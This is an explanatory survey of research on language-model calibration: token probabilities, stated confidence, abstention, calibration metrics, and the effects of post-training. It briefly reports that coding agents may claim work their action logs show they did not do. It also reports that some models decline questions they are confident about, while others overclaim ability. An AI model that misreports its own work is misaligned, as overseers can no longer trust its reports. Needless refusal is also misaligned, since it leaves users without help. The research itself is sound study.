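# Whether language models know the limits of their own knowledge and abilities

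## What does it mean for a model to know its limits, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. People use these programs to answer questions, write software and do office work, but a model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore ask whether a model has usable information about its own reliability. In this literature, a model "knows its limits" if something in its workings, its words or its choices differs between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, which does not require consciousness or a feeling of doubt.

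The unit a model works in is the token, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually with some randomness), appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

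The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only kind of confidence a model has by construction. But this probability applies to one specific wording, and a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same fact. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter or digit.

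Developers first train a base model only to predict text, which already rewards it for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using examples, human preferences or rewards for good results. Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one, and post-training can change both the token probabilities and how the model expresses its certainty in words.

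An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, reads files, changes some of them, perhaps runs tests, and then reports what it did. Its chance of success depends on the whole sequence of actions. Whether or not it succeeds, it may report work that the record of its actions shows it did not do.

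### Signal, statement and decision

When a model is about to get a question wrong, its computation may contain a signal of the error. The model may or may not report that signal when a user asks how sure it is, or act on it by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention.

Researchers can look for the signal without asking the model. They can read the token probability, or train a probe, a small predictor that uses the model's activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer) to estimate whether the answer will be right. They can also measure output consistency by asking the same question many times and seeing how concentrated the answers are. Stated confidence, a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes when asked, requires only a prompt.

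Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe abstention in two stages: a confidence signal forms, and a threshold then turns it into a choice. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and, in a separate pass, had the model rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step verbal scale. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. When the same questions came with an option to abstain, each measure helped predict abstentions even after controlling for the other. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the models, but a high rate may simply reflect a high threshold. GPT-4o's threshold was about 77% confidence, although it had not been given one.

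What the threshold ought to be follows from the stakes. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points and an abstention earn nothing. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected value of $c-(1-c)\lambda$, so it pays only if

$$c\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is at least 50% confident. A penalty of 10 raises that threshold to 91%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 99%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty up to 100 for models that included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. But they also hardly changed how often they abstained, when they should have abstained more as the penalty rose.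 On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 on a normalised scale under penalties of 10 or more. It would have averaged about zero if a simple rule had made it abstain whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. A model that never answers also scores zero, so the improvement is more a measure of the points GPT-5-nano lost by answering than of how good its stated confidence was.

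Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts for coding tasks that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high, so they attempted too much. Models also attempted too much in the experiment described above, but there their decisions ignored their estimates. The stakes in the two experiments differed a great deal, which may account for part of the contrast.

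A model's decisions about whether to answer can also be more cautious than its stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models under a rule that deducted two points for a wrong answer, so a model should have answered whenever its confidence was above 67%. The models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

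### Answers and tasks, before and after

Confidence in an answer and confidence in a piece of work are different quantities. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, start from a measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. They extend it to the probability that an agent succeeds at a task $t$, given the information $\mathcal I$ available when someone asks:

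$$P(\mathrm{IS})=P(\text{agent succeeds on } t\mid \mathcal I)$$

One illustration contrasts knowing the capital of France with fixing a bug by editing files, typing commands and running tests. A model either recalls the capital or doesn't, but whether it can fix the bug also depends on code it hasn't read yet and errors it hasn't made yet.

A model can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at recognizing when it shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with variants on which it should abstain. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks they should carry out than on the variants.

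The information $\mathcal I$ grows as work proceeds. Advance confidence is estimated before the attempt, and after-the-fact confidence is estimated once the answer or work exists. Kaddour and colleagues gave their advance estimator a task description and read-only access to the code, but it could not run anything. Their after-the-fact estimator also saw the proposed change, but not the results of the tests used to evaluate it. Both estimators were separate runs of the same model, so these experiments measure what a copy can judge from the evidence, without any memory of having done the work.

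Advance confidence is hard to isolate because many current models write out long reasoning before they reply. On a short task, such a model can solve the whole problem in its reasoning and then report how sure it is, which would make the estimate after-the-fact confidence. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step coding tasks.

### Measuring confidence, with ten tasks as an example

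For each attempt $i$, all the usual measures require a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$ that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ attempts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

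$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Overconfidence is cruder, being average confidence minus the success rate, when that difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac1N\sum_i p_i-\frac1N\sum_i y_i$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the average level. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random success got higher confidence ($p^+$) than a random failure ($p^-$), with ties counting half:

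$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^+>p^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(p^+=p^-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination in one number, the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks and succeed at four. Model A gives 40% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% on each task where it succeeds and 70% on each where it fails.

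Model A has a single group, with confidence 0.4 and accuracy 0.4, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison of a success with a failure is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $(4\times0.6^2+6\times0.4^2)/10=0.24$.

Model B gave four answers with a confidence of 0.9, all right, and six with a confidence of 0.7, all wrong. Its ECE is $0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.7=0.46$. Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 40%, so it is overconfident by 38 points. This gap is smaller than the ECE because B is slightly underconfident on the answers it got right, which partly offsets its overconfidence on the rest. In all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is $(4\times0.1^2+6\times0.7^2)/10=0.298$.

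| | Model A | Model B | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the four successes | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Confidence on the six failures | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 38 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.298 | 0 |

A has the better ECE, but its estimates don't help a user decide which tasks to hand over. A user who chose B for its better AUROC might believe its 70% estimates, even though every task with that estimate failed in this record. A's Brier score is only slightly better than B's, so it does not settle the choice either. A user who wanted to run only the tasks that are more likely than not to succeed would run none of them based on A's estimates and all ten based on B's.

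A fixed rule can correct B's confidence estimates but not A's. Anyone who has seen B's record can read 90% as 100% and 70% as 0%, which gives the last column of the table. For A, a rule can only replace 40% with another constant $c$. The Brier score then becomes $0.24+(c-0.4)^2$, which is never below 0.24, and the AUROC stays at 0.5 because every task still gets the same confidence. Real corrections work the same way but usually change the estimates less drastically. They need outcomes from earlier tasks, and they work only as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. On material that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the material used to train or check the confidence estimate, reading B's 70% as 0% might be wrong.

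A decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the repair acts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the groups, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and equals $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ here. The sum is $0-0+0.24$ for Model A and $0.298-0.24+0.24$ for Model B. The correction removes B's reliability term and keeps its resolution.

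Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast in their Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall success rate, much as Model A's confidence does. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%.

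A correction can also make a model look better than it is. After reviewing its own finished patches on 100 coding tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average against a true rate of 35%, with an ECE of 0.42. Kaddour and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which passes the estimates through a fitted S-shaped curve, and the ECE fell to 0.01. This could not raise the AUROC of 0.58, because the curve keeps the estimates in the same order. The corrected estimates closely matched the actual success rate on average, but they were still almost useless for identifying bad patches.

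*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on the activations of forecasting models were much better calibrated than the confidence those models stated. The team comes from two companies, one of which built the main model in the study. Probes are trained on outcomes, so some of their calibration comes from that training. To show that the activations hold information missing from the stated confidence, the probes would also have to discriminate better, or beat stated confidence that had been fitted to outcomes in the same way.

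Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize discrimination or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that stated confidence is often badly scaled and agreement among a few samples is coarse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a ranking less useful in deployment than confidence scores that match actual accuracy. The right priority depends largely on whether past outcomes are available. A company that logs the results of thousands of similar tasks can correct the scale itself, so it should care most about discrimination. Someone with a single question has no such record and has to take a stated confidence of 90% at face value.

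All of these measures have limitations. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting B's 70% and 90% answers into one wide group lowers it from 0.46 to 0.38, with no change in the model. Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks of different difficulty, because a model that always gives 10% on tasks it solves 10% of the time scores 0.09 without distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Strong models can also look better than they should, since a model that succeeds at 95% of its tasks cannot be overconfident by more than 5 points. AUROC avoids this problem, but estimating it precisely takes many cases. With 100 tasks, the advance estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

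### One response or repeated attempts

The ten-task example scores a single attempt at each task. Because models choose tokens with some randomness, the same question may bring a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate two targets. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one given response $\hat y$ to a question $x$, written $C(x,\hat y)$, which is 1 or 0. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, the share of responses that would be right if it answered without end:

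$$\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\,[\,C(x,\hat y)\,]$$

Take a question that a model solves 70% of the time. For capability, the ideal confidence is 70%. For one particular response it is 100% if that response is right and 0% if it is wrong. The Brier scores differ accordingly, and Yang and colleagues prove that the gap is exactly the variance of correctness:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{capability}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{response}}]-\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{Var}\bigl(C(x_i,\hat y)\bigr)$$

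A model that gives 70% on this question has a capability score of 0. Its expected response score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$, all of which is variance.

This changes what we can conclude about Model A. If it had a 40% chance of succeeding at each of the ten tasks, then its 40% confidence was exactly right on every task, its capability score is $0.24-0.24=0$, and there was nothing to discriminate. If it would instead always succeed at the same four tasks and always fail at the other six, then the variance is zero, the capability score is 0.24, and its confidence fails to distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't. One attempt per task can produce the same record in both cases. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts, which is why Yang and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question. When they tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the questions it got wrong in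 a single sample had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1.

The choice of target matters in practice when a system can try several times and keep a success. If a model has a 20% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. An oracle that knew only that one sampled response was wrong would forecast zero. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, forecasts for Qwen3-8B with 64 attempts had a mean squared error of 0.154 when they were based on perfect knowledge of one response per problem. Forecasts from an imperfect probe trained to predict expected accuracy had an error of 0.013.

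In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues also corrected the stated confidence, which allows a fairer comparison with probes. They used isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve to outcomes on training questions. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, the correction lowered the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027, slightly better than the probe's 0.031. On the easier TriviaQA, the probe still did clearly better, scoring 0.116 against 0.166 for the corrected stated confidence. So part of a probe's advantage can come from how stated confidence is scaled, which a simple curve can correct, but on some questions the probe remains better after the correction.

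Before a model responds, the natural target for its confidence is its capability, meaning its chance of success over repeated attempts. If a study scores that estimate against a single random attempt, even perfect self-knowledge cannot bring the expected Brier score below the variance of correctness. Once an agent has written a patch, the agent's chance of success on other attempts matters much less, because the person deciding whether to use the patch needs to know whether that patch works.

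## Do the probabilities inside a model match how often it is right?

A model's probabilities are easiest to compare with its results on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is one token. Researchers show the model a question with options A to D and read the probability of each letter just before it replies. Suppose the letters get 0.63, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.90, gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, so the model picks A with 70% confidence.

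The probabilities that base models assign to their answers are often well calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

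A model's confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because its probability for an answer is split among different wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would reply "Canberra" or "It's Canberra" with a probability of 35% each, and "Sydney" or "It's Sydney" with 15% each. No wording gets more than 35%, but the model names Canberra 70% of the time. Longer wordings tend to get even lower probabilities, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Some researchers take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which removes the penalty for length but no longer gives the chance of producing the answer. If an answer has four tokens with a probability of 95% each, the mean is 95%, but the model would produce the whole answer only 81% of the time.

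### Counting answers by meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple avoided the problem by counting answers by their meaning. They put each question to a model 50 times, drawing every token with the probability the model assigned to it. They then reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. For maths they mostly compared the final numbers or formulas, and for trivia a second model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether two answers agreed.

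The model's semantic confidence is the share of its responses that fall in the largest group, a measure of output consistency read as a probability. If 35 of the 50 responses name Canberra, in whatever words, its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where the largest group has a 70% share, that group's answer is right 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The newest were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. The questions came from four datasets:

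- GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level maths
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard

Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a full sentence, or write out its reasoning first. The team used written reasoning only on the two maths sets.

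| | Direct answer (phrase or sentence) | Written reasoning first (maths only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated, on all four datasets | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models answering directly were calibrated regardless of phrasing, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. A model does not have to be good at the questions to be calibrated. A base model that has to answer a competition problem in one word may usually be wrong and still be calibrated, provided its 50 answers vary widely.

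The underconfidence on GSM8K arises because the most common answer can be right even when many of the solutions are wrong. Suppose 30 of 50 written solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 contain different mistakes. The right answer is then the most common, with a share of 60%. If this happens on nearly every problem, answers with 60% confidence are right nearly 100% of the time, although a single solution picked at random would be right only 60% of the time. The share is therefore a good estimate of how often the model is right on one attempt, but it is too low as a measure of confidence in the most common answer.

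Counting meanings removes the effect of how the model words its answer, but the wording of the question still matters. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model asked "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" may give a different spread of answers than when asked "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They took 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets and compared six responses to one wording with one response to each of six paraphrases. The paraphrases gave a better uncertainty estimate without reducing accuracy. They describe this as better calibration, but they measured it by AUROC, so the improvement was in discrimination.

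### How predicting text could produce calibration

Developers train base models to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each piece of training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic calibration is a by-product of this training, since developers do not train base models to be confident in the right meanings.

Take all the questions on which a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and suppose this answer is right only 60% of the time. To keep the sum short, let there be one alternative answer. If the model gives its favourite a probability of $q$, the part of its average loss that depends on the choice between the two is

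$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

At $q=0.7$ the loss is 0.696 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and at $q=0.6$ it is 0.673. Moving ten points of probability to the alternative lowers the loss by 0.023 nats, and the loss is lowest at $q=0.6$. With many alternatives, the reduction is the same if the model divides the extra probability among them in proportion to what they already had.

So a simple adjustment can lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove this part in full. The adjustments they consider scale the probability of every wording of the model's top answer by the same factor, which depends on the model's confidence in that answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version for models that are close to calibrated.

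They assume, but do not prove, that training has already given a base model any of these improvements that are easy for it to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues proved something weaker, roughly that if a network is the best in its class, no adjustment computed by a slightly smaller network would improve it. The assumption is fairly modest, since it does not require the model to be the best possible. It also fits the practice of language model developers, who watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about the error rate, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

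Is the adjustment easy to learn, though? A language model cannot scale down all its Canberra answers at once, because it only ever sets the probabilities of the next token. In the example above, going from 70% to 60% means scaling every Canberra answer by $s=9/14$, or about 0.64, relative to the rest. Each possible next token $t$ must then change according to where it leads:

$$p_{\text{new}}(t)\ \propto\ p(t)\,\bigl[(1-g_t)+s\,g_t\bigr]$$

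Here $g_t$ is the chance that a response continuing with $t$ will end up naming Canberra.

| First token | Probability before | $g_t$ | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the chance of Canberra from 70% to 60%. The total for Canberra is then $0.30+0.50\times0.6=0.60$, as intended.

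This adjustment requires the model to represent, before it produces the first word, that this is a 70% question and where each opening word is likely to lead. The model must therefore be able to predict the spread of its own answers, but it does not need to know which city is the capital.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these values, a small circuit added to the model can carry out the adjustment. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but it may still be hard to learn, so this step is also partly conjecture.

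The theory explains why written reasoning can break calibration. On a hard maths problem, a model that works through the steps usually cannot predict its final answer before writing them, which is why the reasoning is useful. Post-training on rewards or preferences fails a different condition, because it no longer minimises cross-entropy. In both cases, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration but does not rule it out. It also does not predict whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.

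The team also tested the foresight condition directly. They attached a small trainable add-on (a LoRA adapter) to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the GSM8K question alone. This training needs only samples from the model, not correct answers. Where the add-on matched the distribution closely, the original model was well calibrated. The match was poor when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. These results support the mechanism well, but they cover 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

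The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. If most of the training text repeats a mistake, a model lowers its loss by being confident in the mistake.

Most assistants in use today have had reward-based post-training, and many reason in writing before they answer, so the theory gives little basis for trusting the probabilities they assign to their answers.

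### What post-training changes

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is from 2023 and concerns an older model, GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* included two calibration plots for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options matched almost perfectly how often those options were right. Afterwards they matched much less well. The plots cover only token probabilities, so they do not show how well calibrated GPT-4's stated confidence was. They also cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format that comes with it.

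*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of post-training and the chat format in six newer models. Each base model answered MMLU questions. Its post-trained version then answered them twice, first with the same plain prompt and then in its chat format, which marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The table gives the ECE of the option probabilities.

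| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Most of the increase therefore came from changes to the models' weights, though its size varied a lot between models. The ECE roughly doubled for the larger Llama and rose almost sevenfold for the smaller Gemma. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format.

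Rewards can produce overconfidence even if nobody prefers confident answers. Go back to the answer that is right 60% of the time, and pay the model one point for each right answer. If it gives its favourite with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q.$$

This is highest at $q=1$, whereas under cross-entropy the best value was 0.6, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the true answer goes to zero. A model rewarded for being right does best by always giving its most likely answer, so the other 40% disappears from its output. A developer who wants right answers has reason to want this, but a user who samples the model repeatedly will see the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

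Training on preferences creates a similar pressure. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers show the model pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and the loss on a pair is $-\ln\sigma(m)$. Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $m$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss is 0.127 at $m=2$ and 0.018 at $m=4$, and it keeps falling as $m$ grows. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation of confident errors on this continuing pressure. But the pressure weakens quickly as $m$ grows, so the formula doesn't show how far training will push a model in practice. When Huang, Li and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on the same preferences for ten rounds, the gap between its two highest token scores widened steadily, whereas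 a Qwen3 8B model showed no such runaway growth.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two further explanations. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, often favour high-confidence responses whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a "preference collapse" in which training drops alternatives that people choose less often, including some that may be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put much of the blame on incentives. They say developers generally do not measure calibration, so nothing in the process protects it.

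### Which stage does the damage?

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. This still uses cross-entropy, so under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory the model can stay calibrated. They tested Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on examples, and that fine-tuned version after further training with DPO. The first two were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

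Huang and colleagues found that the output already narrows during fine-tuning. They tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published every intermediate model, on about 22,000 factual questions. The entropy of the first token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.6 nats in the base model to 2.8 after fine-tuning, 2.2 after DPO and 1.9 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The whole drop is like going from an even choice among 37 tokens to an even choice among seven.

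A model can become more certain of its first token without becoming more confident in its answer. If fine-tuning teaches it to reply with "Canberra" and never with "It's Canberra", its first-token entropy falls while its semantic confidence stays at 70%. But Huang and colleagues also counted errors among answers with a mean token probability of at least 95%. They report a large rise in these confident errors for Tülu 3, much of it because the model was confident far more often, which also increased the number of confident correct answers. By their figures, though, the error rate among confident answers also roughly tripled. It doubled from about 4% in the base model to 8% after fine-tuning, then rose to 12% after DPO and 13% at the end of training.

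I would not lean on the exact sizes.

Post-training lowers the accuracy of Mistral 7B in one of the paper's tables and raises it in another, and the counts of confident errors for the same models also differ. The 95% threshold applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a three-token answer can meet it with a total probability of only about 86%. The direction of change is therefore a safer finding than the exact numbers.

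The two results may both be right, because Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement in meaning, while Huang and colleagues measured the probability of a particular wording. The theory also predicts calibration only on material like the training data, and trivia questions may no longer resemble that data after a model is fine-tuned on chat examples. Running the 50-sample method on every stage of Tülu 3 would help show whether the results conflict.

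### Recovering the lost calibration

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $T=2$, a pair of options at 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. The model's choice stays the same, but its confidence falls. Developers fit $T$ on questions with known answers.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not suit another. They instead train the model further, rewarding spread-out predictions on held-out questions while still requiring it to fit the right answers. They report results for four post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with the clearest advantage on subjects outside the training data. The method assumes that the model starts out overconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were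 underconfident on GSM8K, so spreading out their predictions would lower confidence that was already too low.

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so some researchers use them as a reference. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) fits a temperature by comparing the two models' final probabilities and the layers where their computations diverge. This doesn't require questions with known answers, so a developer could refit the temperature for each new subject. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) proposes merging the two models, which gives up some of the effects of post-training for better calibration. Both methods require access to the base model, which users of most commercial assistants do not have.

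Other proposals change post-training itself. Huang and colleagues capped the DPO margin, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. On Mistral 7B, this reduced confident errors by only 2% after one round of training, and the 35% reduction they highlight came after eight rounds. ECE still rose with the cap, from 0.279 after the first round to 0.363 after the tenth, compared with 0.410 without it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) keeps the usual reward for right answers and adds one for semantic calibration, which means that agreement among sampled answers tracks correctness.

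## Does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

Most people who use a commercial assistant cannot see its token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. The reply is more generated text, and nothing in how the model works forces the number it states to match the probability it gave its answer. Stated confidence therefore has to be tested separately against how often the answers are right.

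### How researchers ask

| What researchers ask for | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| A number | "85%" |
| A step on a verbal scale | "Somewhat high" |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | "Canberra 80%, Sydney 15%, Melbourne 5%" |
| Whether a given answer is true | "True" |

The last format, P(True), is a hybrid. Researchers put the question in words but take the confidence from the probability of the token "True".

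Comparing confidence stated in words with accuracy requires converting the words into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models choose from seven confidence levels, which they spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67 and "very high" as 1. A model that says "very high" about answers it gets right 95% of the time is therefore scored as 5 percentage points overconfident, even though many people would call 95% confidence "very high".

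In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained a model to state confidence that tracked its accuracy. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence levels assistants state could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues found the same year that stated confidence tended to be too high, and suggested that models may be imitating how people express certainty. Yax and colleagues later found almost no correlation between accuracy and the confidence that models state without special training, and in some tests stated confidence barely varied with a model's size.

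Some evidence supports the idea of imitation. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered questions as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same.

Tian and colleagues' result concerns calibration, so stated confidence could still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 US medical exam questions, using models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. All of the models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also very high (the median for GPT-4 was 100%), but they were above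 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

GPT-4o's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing exam. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports that the model gave a confidence score of 8 or higher, which the researchers counted as high, to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Using only whether the score was high to predict correctness gives an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

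### Hard questions and easy ones

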